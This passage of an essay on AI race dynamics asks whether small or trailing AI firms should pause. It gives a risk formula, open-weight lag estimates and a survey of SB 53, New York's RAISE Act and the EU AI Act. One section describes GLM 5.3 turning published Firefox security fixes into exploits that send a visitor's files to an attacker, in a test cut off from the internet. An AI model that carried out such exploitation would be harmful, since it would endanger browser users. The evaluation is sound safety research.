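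These scores leave out unreleased models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, as saying that Astra, before its general release, was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. It made his team so much more productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. OpenAI has since built a stronger model that it has not released. On the company's own chart of text-prediction error, where lower is better, Parekh read scores of about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, about 0.76 for its public successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 0.73 for the unreleased model. Two labs whose public models score the same may therefore have unreleased models that differ noticeably in strength.

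Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models vary a good deal. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first closed model with the same score on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared only hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

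| What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published 4 November | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, weights published 1 December | 175 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
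| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open-weight models lag by longer on private questions, which suggests that public tests overstate their abilities, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they have seen. By most of these measures, though, the best open-weight maker is months rather than years behind. The entry for Amazon also shows that a large company can trail in AI.

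*How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 were more capable than every earlier open model. If the developer of any one of the other 301 had stopped instead of releasing it, the best open model available that day would have been just as capable.

### The formula for a small firm

Compared with stopping alone, a firm that continues lowers the risk of catastrophe by s × (q − p), where s is the firm's chance of building the most powerful AI first, q is the risk if a rival builds it first, and p is the risk if the firm does. In the base example, p is 10%, q is 20%, and the risk if everyone pauses is 5%. The table keeps these values and changes only s.

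| Chance of being first | Continuing lowers the risk by | Chance of rivals following needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 percentage points | 27% |
| 10% | 1 point | 7% |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.07% |

A firm with a 2% chance faces a 19.8% risk of catastrophe if it continues and 20% if it stops alone. Even if its own AI were perfectly safe, continuing would lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points.

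If the small firm adds more than that 0.2 points of risk, the race argument favors stopping. Suppose its work carries a separate 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps through an accident or a stolen model. A leading firm could argue that the four points of risk it removes outweigh this, but the small firm would make the world more dangerous by continuing. It would also add more risk than it removes if it published a technique that raised its rivals' risk from 20% to 20.3%.

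Rivals may well ignore a small firm altogether, so even the low threshold of 1.3% may not be met. If the chance that they follow is 1%, a pause lowers the expected risk by 0.15 points, slightly less than the 0.2 from continuing. Under the formula, the firm therefore has no strong reason to stop in order to set an example. Either choice changes the risk so little that the firm should pay more attention to the other effects of its work.

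The largest of those other effects may be the firm's influence on its rivals. If its research or example lowered their risk from 20% to 19%, continuing would lower the total risk by about 1.2 points, six times as much as before. Most of that reduction would come from making the rivals' AI safer. A small firm that defends its work on safety grounds should therefore be able to say which rivals it influences and how.

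### A new algorithm

A small firm might matter more if it discovered a much better way to build AI. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded Safe Superintelligence that June to build superintelligence as its only product. The company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said the company was taking a different technical approach from its competitors and had enough computing power to show whether its ideas were right.

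If such an idea raised a firm's chance of being first from 2% to 30%, continuing would lower the risk by three percentage points instead of 0.2. But the replacement premise would then be doubtful. Rivals may take a long time to find the idea, so the firm could delay dangerous AI by years just by keeping the idea secret, whereas a frontier lab that stops today might delay it by only a few weeks.

Physicists faced this choice in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris not to publish its work on the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits. The team published anyway, and other groups were already close to the same results. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to use in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging it kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded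 that graphite would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very hard to get. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the project, but one small group may have slowed a hostile state by withholding one measurement.

A firm usually can't tell which of these positions it is in, because it doesn't know how close others are. It also has investors who expect results. Still, if only one company has made a discovery, it has weak grounds for claiming that stopping would change nothing.

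### Dangerous weights from a trailing firm

A model can be dangerous without being the best. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, ranked six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity. Epoch researchers asked it to attack Firefox, a web browser with more than 200 million users, in a test on computers cut off from the internet. Bogaart and colleagues describe how the model studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, worked out which flaws they repaired, and used those flaws to build web pages that would make a visitor's browser send files from their computer to the attacker.

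GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox this way for about $1,000 each, without human help. It failed against Chrome, though a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

The formula leaves out this danger because it covers only whoever builds the most powerful AI first. A firm with no chance of being first can still publish weights that thousands of people could use to attack others. Whether withholding the weights would help depends on how soon another firm would publish an equally capable model. The firm with the best open-weight model therefore leads a separate race, and it can delay public access by about as long as the next publisher needs to catch up.

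That delay may be short. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, described the open-weight field as far more crowded than the closed one, which had four substantial providers. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) begins its review of ten recent designs with Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not noticed until it released a 400-billion-parameter model in January. But even a few months would let software companies fix many of the flaws a model can find.

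Open-weight makers have used the race argument in at least two forms. In 2021 Connor Leahy, the student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, defended the release of large language models by EleutherAI, a volunteer group he had co-founded. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, he argued that companies had already built bigger models and that researchers with little money needed models to study. This was a reasonable use of the replacement and influence premises, since GPT-J, the group's model that year, was far smaller than GPT-3. By 2024 Leahy was running a small company, Conjecture, and had co-written *The Compendium*, which condemned the race to artificial general intelligence and called for people to stop it. He could hold both positions because EleutherAI's argument for publishing small copies of existing models does not justify building more powerful ones.

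Reflection AI, an American start-up, made a national version of the argument when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called Chinese open models a wake-up call and warned that if America did nothing, somebody else would build the global standard for intelligence. An American model might well win customers from a Chinese one, but it would do little about misuse, because an attacker can download both a careful firm's weights and a careless firm's and use whichever works better.

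### Growing into a frontier lab

Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021, when it raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Five years later it had one of the two most capable public models. A newcomer today can cite this to argue that its present size is a poor guide to what it could become.

The formula already accounts for a newcomer's hope of becoming a serious contender. If it has a 5% chance of becoming one, and a 40% chance of finishing first if it does, its overall chance of finishing first is 2%. It therefore saves the same 0.2 points as before, and it may make the other labs hurry as soon as it enters the race. Most founders expect to do much better than 5%, so a founder's confidence is weak evidence that the firm's chance is higher.

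A newcomer's staff and research can end up at a larger competitor, as happened with Inflection AI. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build personal assistants, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, often warned about the dangers of AI. In March 2024, Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. This gave one of the biggest firms in the race access to what Inflection had learned about building large models. A newcomer that claims to offer a careful alternative should say who would get its staff and research if it failed.

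Founders can reasonably answer that they can revisit the decision later. They might start with safety research and small models, and enter the race only if they found something valuable. The other labs would then have one fewer competitor in the early years, though investors who had put in billions of dollars might not wait.

### Leading on safety from behind

Anthropic's history is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that a company can raise its rivals' standards while it is behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable public model when Anthropic published its first safety policy, yet other labs soon wrote similar policies. But Anthropic already had a competitive model and hired from the same small group of researchers as its rivals, so those rivals had a reason to pay attention.

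ARC Evals (later METR), a nonprofit with no model of its own, also worked with Anthropic on that policy and promoted the idea to other developers. So outsiders can influence frontier labs without competing against them, although ARC Evals still needed a lab that was willing to go first.

Companies much further behind demonstrate less by promising to stop. In 2024 Magic, a start-up that trained coding models, promised to halt development if its models passed set scores on coding benchmarks before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. The promise had no exception for careless competitors, so Magic implicitly rejected the race argument. But the promise required little sacrifice at the time, because Magic's models were not yet close to those scores. A lab whose models had already passed them would have had to stop at once under the same rule, and no frontier lab is known to have adopted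 a similar one because of Magic.

Amodei's claim is therefore most plausible for a close follower and much weaker for companies further behind. It also counts against a common objection to stopping, because if influence fades gradually as a company falls behind, a leader that paused for two months would lose some influence but keep enough to press for better rules.

### Where the law draws the line

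California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law classes those with revenue above $500 million a year as "large". Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of every size must publish basic information about their models, including intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

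New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation because of their capabilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is for developers of these models. It has no revenue threshold, but small companies can comply in simpler ways.

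| | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Can risk bring in a smaller model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the main duties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the main duties | No |
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ operations | None | Yes, if the Commission designates it |

In the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition determines what a covered company must assess but does not affect which companies the law covers.

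Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The act also covered models that cost more than $5 million to train by distillation from a frontier model. The legislature then amended it to match California's revenue threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of one year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

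The amendment made the law less able to cover newcomers. A company that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing could spend $500 million on training without becoming a large developer, whereas the original threshold would have covered it. The final definition of a frontier model also no longer mentions distillation, although a distilled model can be much more capable than its own computing bill suggests because it learned from the output of an expensive one.

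The version of the law published by the New York State Senate counts both a model's original training run and any later changes a developer makes toward the computing total. On one reading, a start-up that adapted a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer without owning many chips. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 avoid most such cases, because a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

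### Exempting small firms

These exemptions can fit the race argument, depending on what the law requires of other firms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies publish documents and report incidents. This takes a frontier lab very little time, so a small firm can't overtake it just by being exempt. A lab can therefore accept the race argument and support exempting small firms from these duties without contradicting itself.

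If a law slowed only the largest companies, less careful ones could take the lead, which is what Anthropic fears would happen if it stopped alone. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is too short for a firm six months behind to catch up during a single wait. But Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived only 64 days after the model it matched. (Its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, so an American law might not bind it, but an exempt American firm could be equally close.) Over the whole path to superintelligence, the modelled delay from 60-day waits is 126 days, about the average lag of the best open-weight models this year. A slowdown of a year or two could let several exempt firms catch up, so a longer slowdown has to cover smaller firms too.

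Small companies often oppose rules on frontier AI development, arguing that they are too small to matter. This may be true, but a company that says so can't also claim that the world would be less safe without it in the race. A company that expects to matter within a couple of years has a weak case for an exemption from rules meant for those years.

Anthropic suggests that independent bodies should decide which developers must prove their systems safe, while sparing smaller ones any "unnecessary compliance burden". For a speed limit, those bodies could measure how far each firm is behind the frontier. An American law might cover every domestic developer within a year of the frontier on an independent index, whatever its revenue, and require the list to be reviewed every few months. Firms further back would have no realistic chance of overtaking the leaders during a short slowdown. A separate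 rule on publishing weights would still need to cover them, because GLM 5.3 could break into Firefox while trailing the leaders by half a year.
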